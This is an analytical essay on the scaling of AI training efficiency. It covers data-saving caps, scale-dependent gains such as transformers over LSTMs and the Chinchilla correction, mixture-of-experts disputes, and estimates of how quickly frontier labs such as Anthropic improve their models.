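Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3% a year, whereas the fourfold yearly growth in training compute requires about twice as many tokens each year. Baron and colleagues cite an estimate that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text in 2026. Even so, data-saving methods may not become worthwhile immediately. Their rule, extended to 10¹³ tokens, implies that ensembles become worthwhile only at about 7 × 10²⁸ operations, hundreds of times more than a run of 10²⁶. This is a very long extrapolation from experiments on at most 400 million tokens,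 and labs will find larger models and a few extra passes over the data worthwhile much sooner.

### When model size stays fixed

Sometimes a developer can't enlarge the model, or doesn't want to. Large models cost more to run for every user, and a new design may not work yet at larger sizes. Data efficiency can then remove the data penalty but not the size penalty, so even a method that needs almost no data has a limited compute edge:

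1. At the old method's best split, the data penalty is α/β times the size penalty. The loss above the floor is therefore (1 + α/β)·A/N^α.
2. Unlimited data efficiency removes the data penalty and leaves A/N^α. The loss above the floor falls by a factor of 1 + α/β.
3. If the old method gets more compute and always splits it in the best way, its loss above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).
4. To catch up, the old method must therefore multiply its compute by (1 + α/β)^((α+β)/(αβ)).

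With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, this is 2.21 to the power 6.5, or about 180.

The answer is sensitive to the exponents. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the published formula fits them badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β to 0.28 made the fit worse. The paper's own estimates, 0.3478 for α and 0.3658 for β, are the better ones to use, and they lower the cap to about 42.

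| Data saving | Compute edge if model size can change | Compute edge at fixed size, 2022 exponents | Compute edge at fixed size, 2024 exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 10× | 7× | 6× |
| 100× | 100× | 27× | 17× |
| 100,000× | 100,000× | 130× | 39× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 177× | 42× |

An edge of 42 is well short of the 250 needed for a one-year jump after a one-year scale-up. The cap would be even lower for many commercial models, because developers train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to keep them small and cheap to run. Their data penalty is already small, so a new method has less of it to remove.

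The cap limits how much a model improves on the same budget. A developer who only wants to match today's performance can keep the old model size, train on D/m tokens and cut training compute by the full factor of m. A very data-efficient method that can't be scaled to larger models would greatly reduce the compute needed to train today's AI but improve frontier capability much less.

### The human comparison

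By adulthood, a person has heard or read roughly 10⁸ words. Stern and colleagues use 50 to 100 million tokens as the human scale. Large language models train on 10¹³ tokens or more, so the gap is about five orders of magnitude. If a new method had an edge that large in compute, a developer could match a run of 10²⁶ operations with 10²¹, for less than $2,000. In the worked model, a challenger with that edge, the incumbents' current compute and a one-year scale-up would cause a jump of more than three years.

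But this gap is the advantage in data, m, and the compute edge is m/k. A model with a trillion parameters spends about 6 × 10¹² operations on each token in training. A person who takes in 10⁸ words in 20 years averages one word about every six seconds, and the brain is active the whole time. If the brain does 100,000 times as much computation per word as the model does per token, this cancels the whole advantage in data and the compute edge is 1. Estimates of a human lifetime's computation are too uncertain to confirm this or rule it out.

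Five OOMs is doubtful even as a value of m, because words are only part of what a person learns from. People also see, touch and try things out, and evolution shaped the brain before any of that. Stern and colleagues point to evidence that human reasoning is largely separable from language skill, so people may learn much of their reasoning from something other than words.

Measuring a compute-equivalent gain also requires equal performance on the same test. No 20-year-old knows as much law, medicine and chemistry as a leading model, and a model probably doesn't need 10¹³ tokens to match an adult's grammar. Developers also choose the amount of data that makes best use of their compute, rather than the minimum they need. Under the Chinchilla formula with the 2024 exponents, an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about a seventh of the tokens, so nearly one of the five orders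 of magnitude may reflect that choice.

The formula is also unreliable when extrapolated that far. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions get worse the further they reach beyond the compute used to fit it. The formula implies that a shortage of data raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount, but Xu and colleagues found in their experiments that it raised the loss of large models more.

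Human brains are good evidence that much more data-efficient learning is possible, but they provide very little evidence about how much compute it would need. The compute edge of a method that learned as people do could be anywhere from less than 1, meaning it needs more compute than current methods, to enormous.

### Where a data edge matters most

A data edge matters most in fields where examples are scarce and compute can't make more of them. In a field with only 10⁸ tokens of useful material, the 2024 constants imply that a model that learns 100 times as much from each token would need only about 7 million parameters to beat a model of unlimited size trained the old way. The constants describe general web text, and a real incumbent would start from a model already trained on a great deal of material from other fields, so the actual gap would be smaller, though the incumbent couldn't close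 it just by buying more chips.

Kim and colleagues also tested their methods on mathematical text, starting from an existing 3-billion-parameter model. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold data saving. That figure probably overstates the saving, because they improved the training settings for the small dataset but kept the original ones for the large one.

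In mathematics and much of programming, incumbents can also use compute to make up for missing data by generating problems with checkable answers. That is much harder for clinical trials of a new drug, or for business decisions whose results take years to appear. Rewriting existing records may not help much either. Qin and colleagues' fitted formula suggests that paraphrasing stops working for models of 7 billion parameters or more, although they tested only smaller models.

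In a field where data is scarce, a challenger could cause a jump with a method that uses compute inefficiently, provided it has enough compute. The incumbents' growing budgets would do little to shrink its lead while it scaled up. But the method would still have to reduce the data needed by more than incumbents can with their own spare compute, which is roughly 4- to 13-fold in the small experiments so far. The jump might also be hard to see on a broad capability index, because most of its tests are in fields where data is plentiful.

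## Experiments on how a method's edge changes with scale

The worked model depends on the edge at the size of the system that the challenger releases, but researchers usually measure an edge on far smaller models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that show how much an edge can differ between the two sizes. They wanted to know which inventions were responsible for a gain that Epoch AI researchers had estimated: language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

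### Many small gains and one large one

The experiments began with ablations, which change one component of a model and leave the rest alone. The ablations compared how much compute each variant of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimiser | 1.67× |
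| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09× |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. The team built a "retro" transformer with four components put back to roughly their 2017 versions. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern design is 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain is 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. (The measured figures come from lines fitted through many runs. Single training curves give 2.7 and 5.9, respectively.) Parts that work well together do badly when only one is swapped out, so each ablation exaggerates the value of its part. A challenger who tests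 improvements one at a time and multiplies the results will probably claim too large an edge.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and about 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The LSTM, a standard language model before 2017, reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token. All the models learned from the same web text, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

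The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. The fitted lines give a ratio of about 77 if extended to the compute that labs used in 2017, when the transformer appeared. The gaps between the modern and retro transformers and between the two optimisers hardly changed with scale.

For 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a correction to how labs divide compute between model size and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Counted in OOMs, the first two make up 3.1 out of 3.5, or 88%, and both are scale-dependent. At 10¹⁶ operations, total progress over the same period may have been only about 20-fold. (Summaries of an earlier version give different figures. MIT FutureTech,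 the team's laboratory, put the share at 91%, extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2025.)

### Why the edge grows

The edge grows with scale because the two curves have different slopes. Suppose loss above the floor at compute C is A·C^(−α) for the old method and B·C^(−β) for the new one, with β larger than α. Both exponents apply to compute, unlike the Chinchilla exponents, which apply to model size and data.

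1. The old method spends C and reaches a loss of A·C^(−α) above the floor.
2. The new method reaches the same loss with C′, so B·C′^(−β) = A·C^(−α).
3. Solving for C′ gives C′ = (B/A)^(1/β) · C^(α/β).
4. The gain is C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

The gain rises with C because α/β is below 1. The fitted exponents are α = 0.067 for the LSTM and β = 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the gain grows roughly as C^0.28. The LSTM needed about 100 times as much compute to reach the stricter loss threshold as the looser one, so the gain should be about 100^0.28 = 3.6 times as large at the stricter threshold. This matches the rise from 7.9 to 29.

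A challenger will care more about how the edge depends on its own compute, C′. The edge grows as C′^(β/α − 1), or C′^0.39, which is a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in C′. In the worked model, a challenger with 1% of the incumbents' compute starts 2 OOMs behind. With a method like this one, its edge is also 0.8 OOMs smaller than it would be at the incumbents' scale, so the total disadvantage is 2.8 OOMs.

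The two curves cross where the gain equals 1, at C = (B/A)^(1/(β−α)). Below that scale, the new method is worse than the old one. For the transformer and the LSTM, the fitted constants put the crossover near 10¹³ operations, which one H100 could perform in a hundredth of a second at its rated speed, so any serious experiment would have used far more compute.

If another method had the same two exponents but needed 100 times as much compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations, it would break even only at about 10²³ operations. Everyone who tried it at small scale would report a failure. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility.

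Whether researchers overlook a method before its crossover depends on how they test it. Comparing two methods at one size shows only which is better at that size, but training each at several sizes can reveal the steeper curve long before it crosses the other. Josephson (2025) describes a dispute about this in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. After a literature review and tests on a 165-million-parameter model, Josephson's team concluded that the most valuable advances take a lot of compute to demonstrate. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research group Forethought, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer groups can run experiments at frontier scale. Josephson answers that a leading lab's "small" experiment now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That seems right to me for outsiders,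 but it also means that a well-equipped lab probably wouldn't miss a method with a steeper curve if it decided to test it.

### How firm the numbers are

The largest transformer run in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate over nearly five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% narrower or wider, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

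The measured slope may also understate how well LSTMs can scale, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. The team notes that plain gradient descent long seemed unsuited to transformers, until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

Other evidence supports the direction of the result more than its size. Epoch AI's researchers had earlier estimated that switching to transformers gave a 60-fold efficiency gain, and Josephson's team had estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10¹⁹ operations. A study of speech models also found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs. But several studies of other architectures and optimisers found that the scaling exponent barely changes, so most improvements don't seem to make the slope steeper.

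### Early and late discovery

Suppose researchers find a method that gains more from added compute than the old one does, at about the scale where the two perform equally, and then scale it up as everyone's budgets grow. Its lead starts at zero. If its slope is like the transformer's, each further OOM of compute is worth 1.4 OOMs spent on the old method. Fourfold yearly growth in compute then counts for about 0.8 OOMs instead of 0.6, which speeds up progress modestly.

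If nobody finds the same method until frontier runs use 10²⁶ operations, the whole accumulated lead can arrive in one release. By the fitted constants, a transformer trained with 10²⁶ operations would match an LSTM trained with about 100,000 times as much. In the worked model, with a four-month run and incumbents gaining 1.2 OOMs a year, that is a jump of nearly four years. Changing the gap between the slopes by a quarter moves the edge to about 5,000 or 5 million, and the jump to about three or five years. (Incumbents who were stuck with LSTMs would probably be gaining less than 1.2 OOMs a year, which would make the jump longer still.)

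Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers a world in which nobody has discovered the transformer by 2026. An algorithm that improves efficiency by a factor of 3 today might improve it by a factor of 100 if it were discovered later, when training runs are larger. But the essay considers such a long delay unlikely, because even a badly built transformer might be 100 times better than an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times better, and a researcher who stumbled on the idea would almost certainly notice. The fitted constants support this, since they imply an edge of about 90 times in a run of only 10¹⁸ operations, which takes about an hour on one H100.

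Large training budgets make a late discovery cause a bigger jump in capability, but they also make a late discovery less likely. For a method to arrive late with a big edge, something other than a shortage of compute has to keep people from finding it sooner. The method might beat existing ones only at large scale, or people might not have had the idea yet, in which case no amount of compute would help them test it. Once the idea is public, though, an experiment that uses little compute can confirm a large edge, and the incumbents can run that experiment too.

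### A correction to the scaling rule

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, a lab with ten times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla result, that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, later replaced this advice.

Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much extra compute a lab uses by following the older, 2020 rule. They assume the Chinchilla loss formula is correct, work out the loss that lab would reach, and calculate how much compute the better split would need to reach the same loss.

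| Compute of a run that follows the 2020 rule | Saving from the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | none |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |
| 10²⁶ | 130× |

A lab that had followed the old rule up to 10²⁶ operations could have matched its best model with less than 1% of the compute by changing two numbers. It would have needed no new architecture, and scaling up would have taken a single training run.

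Labs may not have followed the 2020 rule exactly, so the table doesn't show their actual losses. It uses the 2022 exponents, but the better 2024 estimates change the result little. With them, the saving at large scales grows as C^0.45 instead of C^0.51.

The mistake lasted only about two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers didn't correct it sooner because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. If so, they corrected it fairly soon after it began to matter, which supports Forethought's view that growing budgets expose scale-dependent gains.

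### The dispute over mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Unlike a dense model, it can therefore have a very large number of parameters without using all of them on every token.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this design. They assumed from earlier studies that it gives a constant gain of about 2, and other people think that is too low:

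- A commenter under *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong, estimated a gain of 3 for models that use one expert in 8 and a gain of 6 for one in 32, based on a January 2025 study.
- Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that the gain grows with compute as a power law. They predicted more than 7 at 10²² operations for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time.
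- Forethought cites another study that puts the gain at 20 at just 10²⁰ operations.

People disagree partly because they set up the comparison differently. The commenter points out that a sparse model does best with several times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one, so a study that gives both models the same ratio underrates the sparse one. If the best ratio is 6 times as high, a lab with a fixed compute budget needs about 2.4 times as much text to get the full benefit, so part of the sparse model's compute edge depends on having more data.

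Tian and colleagues checked their prediction with a model that has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion for each token. They trained this sparse model and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The sparse model finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a set of tests, using less than a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for an efficiency gain of about 7 times at that scale, but weaker evidence that the gain grows with scale, because it compares only one pair of models.

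*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a reason to doubt that the edge grows with scale. In its analysis, sparse and dense models have the same scaling exponents if one counts only active parameters, and extra experts mainly change the constants.

The dispute also affects the historical accounting. If the gain at 2023 scale was a factor of 7 instead of 2, the reconstructed total rises from 3,360 to almost 12,000, and the unexplained part of Epoch AI's 22,000 shrinks from a factor of 6.5 to less than 2.

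### Recent alternatives to the transformer

Some researchers have since returned to recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, because the computation they need to process a text grows in proportion to its length. The computation in a transformer's attention mechanism grows with the square of the length.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, in 672 training runs. The models had up to 7 billion parameters, and the runs used between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² operations, far more than in Gundlach's experiments. xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across the whole range, but its curve is no steeper. At about the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the exponent is 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer, so xLSTM's edge stays roughly constant or shrinks very slowly as compute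 grows. The edge does grow with the length of the training texts, because attention takes up a growing share of the transformer's compute.

A modern recurrent network scales about as steeply as a transformer, so the LSTM's shallow slope in the older comparison probably comes from its particular design rather than recurrence itself.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid model that replaces three of every four attention layers in a transformer with recurrent ones. They fitted Chinchilla-style curves to models of up to about a billion parameters and couldn't statistically distinguish the hybrid's exponents from the transformer's. When they fixed the exponents at a shared value, the hybrid had a clearly lower data penalty. They project that its saving in tokens rises from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion.

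They then trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens. It matched the loss of a closely comparable transformer with 35% fewer tokens, making it about 1.5 times as data-efficient. The same projections suggest a crossover for a purely recurrent version, which would need more data than the transformer at 1 billion parameters but 1.7 times less at 70 billion. The 70-billion estimate depends on extrapolating to models 70 times larger than any in the fit, with uncertain exponents.

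An efficiency edge of 1.5x or 2x is far smaller than the 250x needed for a one-year jump in capability after a one-year scale-up. The edge over incumbents' current methods may be even smaller, because both studies used dense transformers as the baseline and many labs now use mixture-of-experts models.

Commenters under *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* disagree about what to expect from the next big change. One argues that if two changes produced most of the progress, nobody can know what a third would do. Another replies that two is a small sample, and that the remaining improvements were so minor that better algorithms without more compute would be a "damp squib". Only the switch from LSTMs to transformers replaced the architecture, so there is just one example of a change of paradigm.

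### Beyond pretraining loss

These slopes all describe pretraining loss, and a method's edge in loss can differ from its edge in ability. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to match the transformer's loss but 49% fewer to match its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. At the end of pretraining, though, the hybrid was slightly worse than the transformer at programming.

Nobody has measured a comparable curve for the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Forethought suspects that the gain from this training grows with scale. A model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward the successes, and small models level off much lower than large ones. To measure the gain, researchers would need to control for the many steps that come before this training.

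Some gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, the removal of low-quality text before training. Filtering helped at small amounts of compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. A challenger whose method works by choosing better examples could likewise lose the edge it showed in small experiments when it scales up.

### Choosing a reference method

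When an edge grows with scale, its size depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over a dense transformer stays at 2, the constant value assumed for it. Both figures describe the same models, and nobody invents anything new during the series. A published rate of algorithmic progress can therefore overstate how quickly incumbents are improving on their *current* methods, which is the rate that determines how fast a challenger's edge shrinks.

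The same problem came up in a discussion of how far AI could advance by automating its own research. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) wrote that thirty years of progress in one year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a paradigm shift that brings massive progress without much more effective compute. A commenter on the forum post of the same title was puzzled by the second option, because more capability means more effective compute by definition.

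The reply, evidently from Davidson, was that the size of the improvement depends on which paradigm is used to measure it. A new paradigm might bring more than ten years of progress and more than 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute in the old paradigm's terms, but the improvement might look like "just a couple of OOMs" in its own terms. Davidson's example is a method in which each doubling of compute adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today.

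In that example the new exponent is about ten times the old one, so each extra OOM of compute improves the new method as much as ten would improve the old. This weakens an argument against very large jumps that assumes a constant edge. A ten-year jump takes an edge of 12 OOMs, which seemed absurd because a constant edge of that size would shrink a run of 10²⁶ operations to 10¹⁴. If the slope is ten times as steep, a new system trained with 10²⁶ operations can be 12 OOMs ahead, measured in the old method's compute, even though matching today's best system still takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, only 16 times less than now. Below about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the new method would be worse than the old one.

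Such a slope would also make differences in compute matter much more among those who adopt the method. A lab with a tenth of the leader's chips would be one OOM behind in compute, which would be equivalent to a gap of ten OOMs with the old method, or about eight years of progress at the 2025 pace. The slopes in the experiments are far smaller. The new exponent is 1.4 times the old one for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and about twice the old one for the Chinchilla correction at large scale.

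## Measurements of how fast the leading labs improve

The worked model assumes that the incumbents improve by 1.2 OOMs a year, and its answer is very sensitive to that figure. For a one-year jump after a one-year scale-up with equal compute, the required edge is the square of the incumbents' yearly gain. If their yearly gain is three times what people think, the challenger needs nine times the estimated edge. With a three-year scale-up, the required edge is the fourth power of the yearly gain, so the same error makes the estimate 81 times too small.

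The yearly gain is the growth in physical training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year in 2025. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. That money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so it is only a rough guide to the size of training runs. Most of the disagreement is about the gain in efficiency.

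### The historical estimate

Ho and colleagues (2024) made the standard estimate for 2012 to 2023. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), they found that the pretraining compute labs needed for a given level of capability fell about threefold each year. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns about the dangers of superintelligence.) Compute also grew fourfold a year, so effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

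This estimate leaves out everything labs do after pretraining and stops before reasoning models appeared. It also includes the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales, so by 2023 labs were probably improving on their own latest methods more slowly than threefold a year.

### Putting models on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, covers later models and counts anything that raises test scores, including post-training. Old and new models seldom take the same tests, because a test that is hard for one generation is trivial for the next. The team got round this in four steps:

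1. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit better scores 73%.
2. A program finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no test in common still end up on the same scale, because other models link their tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team used one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to fix both.
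3. If a developer trains several sizes of model with the same recipe, capability should follow C = k·ln F + b, where F is training compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, give an average k of 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 units.
4. The remainder, b, is the capability that compute doesn't explain. Among frontier models it rose by 0.297 units a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a lab would need e^(0.297/0.168) times as much of it, which is about six times.

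The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations give 5× and 4× a year, and the third gives 20×, which the team distrusted but had no strong reason to drop. Allowing for statistical error, the range is 1× to 50×. When the team followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9×.

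The same numbers imply a total pace of 1.4 OOMs a year, or about 26-fold, since frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year and each OOM corresponds to 0.39 units. This is somewhat faster than Redwood Research's 15-fold, but the difference is well within the error, since using k from the second Llama generation gives 16-fold and using k from the third gives almost 100-fold.

An average over several years also obscures the acceleration of about 90% in April 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links to reasoning models. The slope since then is 0.689 units a year, which converts to 1.8 OOMs a year. I put less weight on the 1.8 figure because the conversion uses ordinary Llama models to measure the gains of models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

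### Catching up with an existing level

MIRI's own estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025 and scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, it identifies every model that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average using weights that the post calls subjective falls 60-fold. For the following year, the post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold.

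A commenter under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong objects that the result is due mainly to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a given level of capability used ten times as much compute as the best methods of the day required, and a model a year later uses a sixtieth as much as the first, the best methods have improved only sixfold. The commenter expects the analysis would agree with earlier work if it excluded those two models.

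Even if the 60-fold efficiency gain is right for catching up, it doesn't belong in the worked model, because followers have two advantages that the leader lacks: they can train on the leader's outputs, and they know that the level is reachable. Combining that gain with fourfold growth in compute would raise the model's estimate of the edge needed for a one-year jump from 250 to about 58,000.

### How much comes from the learning algorithm

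Steven Byrnes, who expects a different paradigm to replace large language models, thinks most of these figures describe something other than better learning algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, come to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5 for five smaller changes together, and another 2 for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't cover.

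He puts the rest of the progress under other headings:

- **Long texts.** New forms of attention made it affordable to process long inputs. Byrnes thinks this matters a lot but can't put a number on it.
- **Optimisation for particular hardware.** Engineers might make a careless first version 20 times faster, and still find a factor of 3 many months later. But this has a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
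- **Data.** Labs pay experts to write training material and generate more with their own models.
- **New kinds of training,** such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, which add abilities that an efficiency figure doesn't capture well.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat, seven years later, costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, optimisation 2.5 and better data 8. These factors are guesses, chosen so that they multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. The total is more useful, because dividing it by the factor of 6 for hardware leaves a 100-fold saving, or just under twofold a year.

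Part of the gap between twofold and sixfold is probably due to scale, because GPT-2 was tiny and some methods help large models more. Part is due to what each comparison includes. Labs have spent heavily on reasoning training and expert data, which raise scores on hard tests that no model of GPT-2's size could attempt. So Byrnes can be right about the learning algorithm while the Rosetta Stone figure is right about capability. Capability is the relevant measure for the worked model, because a challenger has to beat the incumbents' whole product.

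His factor of 10 may still be too low, even though he had already raised it from 3–5 after comments on an earlier version. One reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, credits a new optimiser called Muon with about a factor of 2, which is as much as he allowed for all the tricks he left out. The reply also points out that Gopher, a model from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense, and that Gopher's paper describes no obvious algorithm that would explain this. This is good evidence that large efficiency differences can go unexplained, but poor evidence of steady progress, because the older model was more efficient.

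Byrnes also disputes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that better methods and more efficient use of hardware improve efficiency by about 4× a year. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2×, some of 2× and a few of 10×. He cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year and thought the pace had probably risen a lot since. Byrnes replies that Amodei's rate would imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, far more than he can account for, and he suspects double counting.

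Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' rated speed. It then buys more chips, and use falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Engineers later bring it back to 60%. This is a real 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting it twice. In the worked model, this mistake would multiply the yearly gain by 1.5 and the edge needed for a one-year jump after a one-year scale-up by 2.25.

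Byrnes admits that he has no experience training language models and that Amodei knows far more about it. Amodei's 4×, multiplied by fourfold growth in compute, also gives a total of 16×, almost exactly Redwood Research's figure. This agreement is less impressive if both factors include some of the same hardware gains.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders assumed

In December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a reason to credit more of the progress to efficiency. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, attributed a large part of the recent gains to better algorithms on the day Kaplan's article appeared. He said these algorithms let a model reach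 a higher level with the same compute or less.

Most of the 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

If outsiders overestimated recent compute, they underestimated recent efficiency. Suppose their compute estimate was correct for a model from two years ago but three times the true value for today's model. The efficiency gain over those two years is then three times what they calculated, so a yearly gain of 6× becomes about 10×. The total pace of improvement doesn't change, because test scores rose by the same amount either way.

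Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also reports a rate of 10× a year, as a rumour from the companies. He guesses how they calculate it and illustrates with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. By the 2025 scaling curve, the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the lab reports an efficiency gain of about 3. At the 2025 scale, the new methods might have cut the operations needed by a factor of only 2.5, because some improvements work better in larger runs. Davidson cares about the difference because he wants to know how far software could improve with a fixed stock of chips. It matters less for a challenger, who has to overcome the same tenfold advance in both calculations, since the incumbent's best model has moved from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶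 operations on the 2025 curve.

The small training runs help both outsiders and incumbents. At the rental prices used for the worked model, 10²⁶ operations cost about $185 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to You, so a run of that size would take less than 2% of one quarter's spending. If Anthropic found a much better method and diverted $1 billion to it, the run could be five times as large, and the method would need only a fifth of the efficiency edge to cause a jump. Anthropic already uses those chips for other work, though, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic has proposed that labs publish three measures, including compute allocation, which would show how much compute they could divert.

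### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The other new evidence comes from METR's staff, who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

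METR estimates that AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is a doubling, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) give the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes it as the previous twelve months.

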